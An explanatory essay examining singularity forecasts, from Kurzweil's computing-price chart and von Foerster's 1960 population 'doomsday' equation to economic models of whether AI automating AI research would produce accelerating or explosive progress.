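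The date of 2045 comes from the computing chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the calculation in his 2005 book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's purchases will then add 10²⁶, as much as all human brains combined.
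3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's purchases will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he considered the third step, but not the second, profound enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts found no clear reason for this choice. If machines equal to all of humanity arrive every year in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why the disruption would not begin until the 2040s. Kurzweil's later book keeps the date, but its publisher describes the event as people connecting their brains to AI and enhancing their intelligence a millionfold.

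The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from copying the brain's design, since brain scanning was improving exponentially too. AI Impacts noted that he never compared the speed of that work with that of hardware progress, so he had not shown that the software would be ready on time.

### What happened to the price of computing

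In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2023, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI. That is about 2 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, or a hundredth of what he predicted. Correcting for inflation or counting less precise arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

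The doublings have also become slower. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of about ten and a half months by 2026. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In a later talk, quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page that tracks his statements, Kurzweil put the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months. Computing has become cheaper very quickly for decades, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking, as it would have to for Kurzweil's law to differ from an ordinary exponential.

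This matters for the 2045 date because getting from 2 × 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes about 39 doublings, or nearly a century at two and a half years each. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability much faster than chips have become cheaper, as the 700-fold saving since GPT-2 shows, so AI is not necessarily a century behind schedule. Kurzweil himself multiplies hardware gains by software gains, but then the date no longer follows from the chart he used to derive it.

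### When an exponential bends

Many things that seem to grow exponentially are really following an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The usual equation is

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K),

where K is the ceiling. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. When X reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling, an exponential fitted to the early data is still only 11 per cent too high, which is easy to miss in rough historical figures. A little over three doubling times later, the exponential is twice the true value, and after another three it is ten times too high. Early data therefore reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

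In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to 13 lists of milestones from the Big Bang onwards. He preferred the S-curve and concluded that complexity had already reached the curve's midpoint, so the rate of change had peaked and would decline. Kurzweil later used much of the same material to argue that change would keep accelerating.

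Kurzweil agreed that any particular technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, so the series as a whole stays exponential. In computing, electromechanical calculators were followed by relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth technology. He also rejected the comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. He said that technology depends mainly on ingenuity and the previous generation of tools, and that the physical limits of matter and energy were more than a century away.

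Computing has moved from one technology to the next four times, which is reasonable evidence that it will do so again. It is weaker evidence that the next technology will arrive on time or improve as quickly. Computing since 2001 is a fairly good test of Kurzweil's argument. Engineers did find new sources of progress, mainly in processors that do many calculations in parallel and in less precise arithmetic, which supports him, but the doubling time still more than doubled.

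Kurzweil may also have cherry-picked technologies that fit his law, as *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* suggests. Air travel is an obvious counterexample, since today's airliners cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Kurzweil says that the law is easiest to measure in information technology, but he also claims that it applies to all technology.

Even if exponential growth never slows, there is no date at which it becomes infinite. The curve has no special steep section either, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. The writer Kevin Kelly made this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that people anywhere on the curve would see a singularity just ahead. Kurzweil accepts the mathematics, but he defines the singularity as the time when change becomes too fast for unenhanced human minds to follow, and a price chart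 can't show when that will be.

### Counting milestones

Charts of milestones can also mislead because people remember recent events better than distant ones. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed historic events that appeared to converge on the twenty-first century, but he warned that this difference in memory might have created the pattern.

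This effect could make history seem to accelerate even if it didn't. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate, but the chance that a historian lists one is proportional to 1/T, where T is how many years ago it happened. The average gap between listed events is then proportional to T, so listed events from around a thousand years ago will be about ten times further apart than those from around a hundred years ago. Kurzweil plotted the time before the present against the time to the next event, both on logarithmic scales. On such a chart, these gaps would form a straight line leading down to the year the chart was drawn, whether that was 1900 or today.

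Kurzweil responded to complaints about selection by combining 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but not a bias that they all share. Technology clearly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth, but the charts are a poor way to measure how much faster and an even worse way to date a singularity.

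### The population curve that ended in November 2026

Population is easier to count than milestones, and the forecast that it would become infinite in 2026 has now reached its date. Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in the journal *Science* in 1960, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural hazards better and grow faster. They wrote the growth rate as

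(1/N) dN/dt = aN^(1/k),

where N is the number of people, and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, which made the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. The solution was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is in mid-November 2026. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives a simplified version in which population is a constant divided by the number of years left. Each doubling then takes half of the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. On the original calculation, the doubling time should have fallen to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025.

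The date was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who pointed this out and noted that the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

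Population growth probably accelerated for a real reason. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Michael Kremer tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), with estimates going back a million years, and found that larger populations had grown faster through most of history. But the curve fitted to the population data was easier to match than two thousand years of data suggest, because it shows fewer than five doublings between the year 1 and 1958, and many of the early figures were rough guesses.

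| Year | Population from the formula, in billions | Actual population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates population's break from the forecast to around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. The break resulted from a slowdown that had begun thirty years earlier. According to the UN figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2025), population growth peaked in 1963 at 2.28 per cent a year. The formula gave only about 1.6 per cent for that year, so population got ahead of the curve, and the totals still seemed to fit the forecast for three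 decades after growth began to slow.

Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Cohen said von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That criticism is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, which proposed a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", and estimated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to regulate itself first.

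On the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to a UN-based figure published a month earlier in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a growth rate of about 0.83 per cent for 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates a slightly lower population of 8.2 billion for July and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

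### Growth modes and an exploding economy

Economists have looked for the same pattern in world output. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, divided the past two million years into periods of exponential growth. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each period was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before, and output multiplied a few hundredfold before the next period began. If the pattern continued, a new period might begin within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days.

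Hanson wrote that the data only "weakly" suggested this, which seems right. Three modes give only two transitions, too few to show whether a third is due. His doubling time for industry also looks too short, since the world economy has taken roughly 15 to 25 years to double since 1950. Still, his account doesn't require growth to approach infinity. Under his account, growth could stay steady for centuries and then jump when someone invents the next equivalent of farming, so a smooth trend would give little warning of a jump.

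David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his equation, the growth rate can rise, fall or stay the same as the economy gets larger, and the data determine which. He added random shocks, so the model produced a range of possible futures. In the best fit, the growth rate rose as the economy got larger, and in the median projection output became infinite in 2047.

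Roodman did not expect infinite output. He treated the result as a sign that the world economy has been unstable over the long run and that his model leaves something out. When he added natural resources, one of the omissions, the economy could collapse instead of exploding. He also found that growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier data would have suggested. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model implies, which is worrying because it resembles the population curve after 1963.

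The early data are another weakness. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. He thought the figures also fit long periods of slow growth and one exceptional jump, the industrial revolution. Roodman's statistics can describe uncertainty about the future, but they can't make up for missing historical records.

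### Could AI restart the old loop?

In *1960* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander connected the population curve to AI. He described a loop in which more people produced better technology and better technology supported more people. The loop broke around 1960, when population growth began to slow. AI might restore it, because money could then buy machines that do research.

A simplified model shows why this would matter. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers, and suppose that

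dA/dt = cRA.

Suppose technology (A) grows at a rate proportional to R × A, where R is the number of researchers. Before birth rates fell, technology determined how many people the world could feed, so R rose in proportion to A. Growth was therefore proportional to A², which makes A infinite at a finite date, as in von Foerster's curve. After birth rates fell, richer countries no longer produced more people, and if R stays constant, A grows only exponentially. But if companies can buy computers that do the work of researchers, a richer economy buys more of them, R rises with A again, and growth is once more proportional to A².

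This argument is better than extending a curve because it explains both why growth once accelerated and why the acceleration stopped. It also doesn't require people to have more children or machines to be smarter than people. Machines as capable as ordinary researchers would be enough if their number could grow with the economy. But the argument makes strong assumptions. The machines have to replace researchers, not just assist them, and companies have to spend their extra income on more machines. The equation also assumes that a researcher who starts with twice the technology makes twice as much progress. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, growth could slow even with the loop restored.

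A trend without a mechanism is therefore useful mainly for forecasting the same quantity over a short period, which is better measured in doublings than in years. Von Foerster and colleagues described their forecast as extending the data by only 4 per cent in time, but they had observed fewer than five doublings and were predicting an infinite number. Kurzweil had much more evidence, with over 30 doublings by 2001, and computing did keep getting cheaper. But he was wrong about the pace, and his data could not show how much computing it would take to transform society.

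Past acceleration is some evidence that advances in technology can speed up further advances, and a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent. But it doesn't make a singularity inevitable, because one such feedback loop ran for thousands of years and then stopped within a generation when people's behaviour changed.

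## How strong must the feedback be for progress to keep accelerating?

Machines that could do the work of researchers might restart the old feedback loop between technology and population, but only if the extra research outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have worked out how strong the feedback must be, but recent estimates for AI are so close to that threshold that modest changes in the data move them from one side to the other.

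### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for machine self-improvement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, the formula was meant to help readers think about how long the step from human-level machines to superintelligence would take. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

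The ratio shows why self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Its doubling time keeps shrinking only if the ratio rises faster than intelligence does.

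In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his warning that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner, and that his equations were "intended for illustration only". One writer in *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. The main reasons to expect low recalcitrance were one-off events, such as the chance to use spare hardware, so the argument depended on an enormous rise in optimization power. Bostrom's formula can't easily settle that disagreement, because nobody knows how to measure optimization power or recalcitrance.

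### An equation for research

Economists use a more measurable version, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

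Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = L^λ / A^β.

This is Bostrom's ratio applied to percentage growth, with L^λ as optimization power and A^β as recalcitrance. If the number of researchers stays fixed, A^β rises while L^λ does not, and growth slows. Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones attributed steady technological growth to a population that had also grown exponentially.

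For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom have to rise equally fast. That happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β.

Economists call this ratio the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Economists can estimate it from two historical growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

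### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI can do all of the research as well as people can. On a fixed stock of chips, K, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = KA. Putting KA in place of L gives

dA/dt = K^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Growth is faster than exponential if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires **λ to be greater than β**. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies research output by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β, so growth speeds up if the first factor is larger. Equivalently, the return to research must be above 1.

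A field with a return of 0.8 can grow steadily for as long as people keep adding researchers. If AI takes over the research and nobody adds chips, the same field slows down. A feedback loop is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. For example, better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, yet the price of computing has not fallen faster and faster.

The step L = KA makes the simplifying assumption that algorithmic advances cut the cost of running AI researchers as much as the cost of training them. Ord also points out that the model describes a "labour explosion", with more and more workers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI companies could also use their research to make the workers smarter.

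The gap between λ and β makes an enormous difference, but it takes time to show. Call the gap s, and suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year at the moment AI takes over. Then, with A starting at 1,

dA/dt = gA^(1+s), where g = ln 3, or about 1.1.

| Time since AI took over | Efficiency if s = −0.2 | Efficiency if s = 0 | Efficiency if s = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
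| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 9.0 | 18 |
| 3 years | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 years | 23 | 81 | about 38,000 |
| 4.55 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The first column could come from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, and the last from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. After three months, the three cases differ by about 1 per cent. Even after a year, they range only from 2.7 to 3.5, while published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on what they cover. A year of such data therefore could not show which of the three cases applies.

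### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

The infinity in the last column depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. So we can't tell from rising growth rates alone whether A is on a path to infinity at a finite date or will stay finite.

Ord's more important objection is that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate from its present pace to a much faster exponential as machines replace people, then level off as it approaches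 some limit.

A minimum generation time rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. Under the equation dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one unit of time if it starts at 1. If improvement instead comes in steps, with each step adding A², the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At two steps a year, A grows more than three-millionfold in two and a half years.

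### From algorithms to capabilities and back

So far the model has assumed that AI can already replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a threshold that also applies while people still do much of the work, so they added AI capabilities to the loop. Better algorithms raise capabilities, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They measured each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

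Elasticities multiply along a loop. Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable AI makes discovery 0.8 per cent faster. Through this loop, 1 per cent better algorithms speed up discovery by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent. The effects of separate loops add up. Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, and the exponent 1 − β in Jones's equation measures that effect. If it is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

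Progress accelerates without outside help only if the total is above 1. At 0.9, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency speeds up discoveries by only 0.9 per cent, so the percentage growth rate falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rose to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and growth would start to accelerate. Because the links multiply, one very weak link makes the whole loop weak.

### The 15 per cent threshold

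To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and research effort combines people with the computing power they use. For the first factor, the paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips all grow about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the third factor, models have gained about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. The calculation assumes that better algorithms help as much as extra compute does.

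Nobody has measured the second factor well, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, one index point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

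Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies from around that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold uplift in a company survey. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

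### Changing the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is the staff's own estimate, and it covers human tasks, which are only part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Cunningham and colleagues do not apply their formula to other published figures, but it gives only about 4 per cent a point for a twofold uplift over the same 16 points.

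The threshold is less certain than the 9 per cent, because it depends on the return to research. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which the paper lists but does not use in its calibration, covers all stages and puts the growth at tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the return rises to ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, low enough for the fourfold uplift to meet it.

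| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Fourfold uplift (9%) | Twofold uplift (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Strong enough | Too weak |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | Too weak | Too weak |

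The last row is hypothetical, but research effort may well be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year, the 9 per cent would fall short even with tenfold growth in efficiency.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first 12 points had doubled researchers' productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent a point, above the original threshold. No one has published data that would show whether this has happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

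Another way to estimate the missing factor uses spending instead of surveys. Figures cited in the paper imply that one index point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. Even at 30 per cent, AI workers would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold. AI companies do not publish this share, but the paper assumes that it is still low.

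On balance, this evidence moderately favours the paper's conclusion that the loop was not yet strong enough. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When AI can do only some of the work

Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI helps research overall, which leaves open what happens as AI takes over one research task after another. Tadepalli (2026) models this process in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He holds constant the number of human researchers and the computing power that runs the AI.

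The tasks depend on one another, so a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. With the degree of dependence he assumes, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, however many copies were running. At 90 per cent of tasks, the ceiling would be about 370-fold. Greater efficiency can only bring output closer to the ceiling, so capability has to keep rising as well. But greater capability alone would spread the same computing power over more tasks. Efficiency and capability therefore each have their own return to research effort, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1.

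Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52). He drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, and 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. This figure is not quite the probability of an explosion, because his model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training models or running experiments.

His main unknown is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which also moves the threshold in the table above. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth led to an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on algorithmic efficiency would therefore be more useful for assessing the chance of an intelligence explosion than another survey of engineers' self-reported productivity.

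### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, which works much like k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor:

R = χa/σ.

The strength of the feedback can be written as R = χa/σ. Here a is how much a small advance in AI would raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The advance also makes further progress harder, by an amount σ (sigma). Suppose a small advance could make research 6 per cent more productive, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5. Because R is above 1, the effects of the advance grow from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, they fade.

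The formula does not include the number of researchers or the size of the budget. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that spends more makes progress faster, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner, so R stays the same. Rapid progress is therefore not enough to show that AI research is amplifying itself. Research can also amplify itself without rapid progress, because when R is only just above 1 the amplification is slow and looks like an ordinary good year. To detect amplification, researchers would have to measure whether each advance was making the next one easier to produce.

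The length of the development cycle limits how fast a gain can be amplified. However large the budget, a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise it to about fivefold.

Amplification can also end. Burtsev assumes that every approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets much harder near it, so R eventually falls back below 1. He ran the model with different values of a. In his baseline, which has no feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a wide set of tasks, arrives after 24 years. The peak values of R below are calculated from his formula.

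| Scenario | a | Peak R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence himself and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly. The pattern across the rows is more useful than the dates. In the second row, R never comes close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third, R barely passes 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, but the wait from AGI to superintelligence falls from 72 years to 12. Feedback too weak to sustain itself could therefore still bring superintelligence much sooner.

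Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for acceleration to end, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress is dramatic for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process too. In Burtsev's model, a new scientific idea can likewise raise the limit and start another burst.

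Burtsev also shows that looking at one company at a time can be misleading, because a company's own loop can be too weak to sustain amplification while the industry as a whole is past the threshold. For example, two laboratories might each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, which is too low to sustain amplification alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined R is 1.1.

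### Money as part of the loop

All these thresholds apply when computing power is fixed or set independently of AI progress. But more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This is a version of the loop in section 3, where a richer economy buys more machine researchers.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of these economic loops adds to that of the research loop. Their figure of 9 per cent a point gives the research loop a strength of about 0.56, so economic loops would have to contribute the other 0.44. They do not make this calculation, but their formula implies that economic loops would contribute enough if each index point raised the money available for training chips by about 7 per cent. The industry's revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so 7 per cent may seem small, but nobody knows how much of that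 growth comes from better models and how much from more customers discovering existing ones.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In its model, advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough. Modest automation outside software can therefore matter, but the simulation starts from fully automated software research, which is the step most in doubt.

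The research organization Forethought estimates in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that there is about a 50 per cent chance that AI improving its own software would be enough to sustain acceleration. It puts the chance at about 65 per cent for AI improving chip technology and about 80 per cent for AI expanding chip production. These figures are the writers' judgements, and all of them assume that AI has already automated the research.

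The loops with the best odds are also likely to be the slowest, since a chip factory takes far longer to build than a new algorithm takes to test. They also depend more on people outside the laboratory. AI companies still pay for most of their research and computing with investors' money instead of revenue, so the economic loop depends largely on how much investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken if those expectations fell.

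## Will improvements become harder to find faster than AI can find them?

If AI takes over research, progress will keep accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Economists have measured that difficulty in several industries and found that each advance usually takes much more research than the last.

### Chips, crops and drugs

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, contains the best-known measurements of research productivity. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For example, if raising crop yields by 2 per cent a year once took 100 researchers and now takes 200, research productivity has halved. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

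Their leading example was Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, according to a finding by Bloom that Thorstad cites. The doublings continued only because research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in agriculture and medicine, and Thorstad adds figures from other studies. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so a dollar of research bought about half as much growth. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Stricter testing rules also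 made drugs more expensive to develop, so scarcer ideas probably explain only part of that fall.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours, and he considers this claim so improbable at the outset that it needs very strong evidence. That is a fair demand for a prediction of such enormous change, but the weaker claim that AI progress will speed up for several years needs less evidence. Growth over many orders of magnitude is also less unusual in computing than elsewhere. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

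His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the deepest and hardest to catch. The pond gets harder to fish however good the anglers are. He concedes that part of the slowdown comes from people having to learn more and more before they can contribute, and that machines are much better at absorbing large amounts of knowledge. But he argues that even a small decline in productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

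Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only ten times faster. That would still be a dramatic speed-up, and the limit would rise if AI learned to do some of the remaining tenth. But Thorstad is right that a single major bottleneck is enough to prevent an explosion if neither people nor machines can overcome it.

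Physical limits will eventually stop growth. Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts are good evidence against endless hardware growth, but they have little bearing on how much algorithms could improve.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent when the number of transistors on a chip grew 33 million-fold. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

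This is a good reason not to treat computing power as a measure of intelligence, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten with each gain. Self-improvement depends mainly on how much more research a better system can do, which may rise quickly even if its test scores rise slowly.

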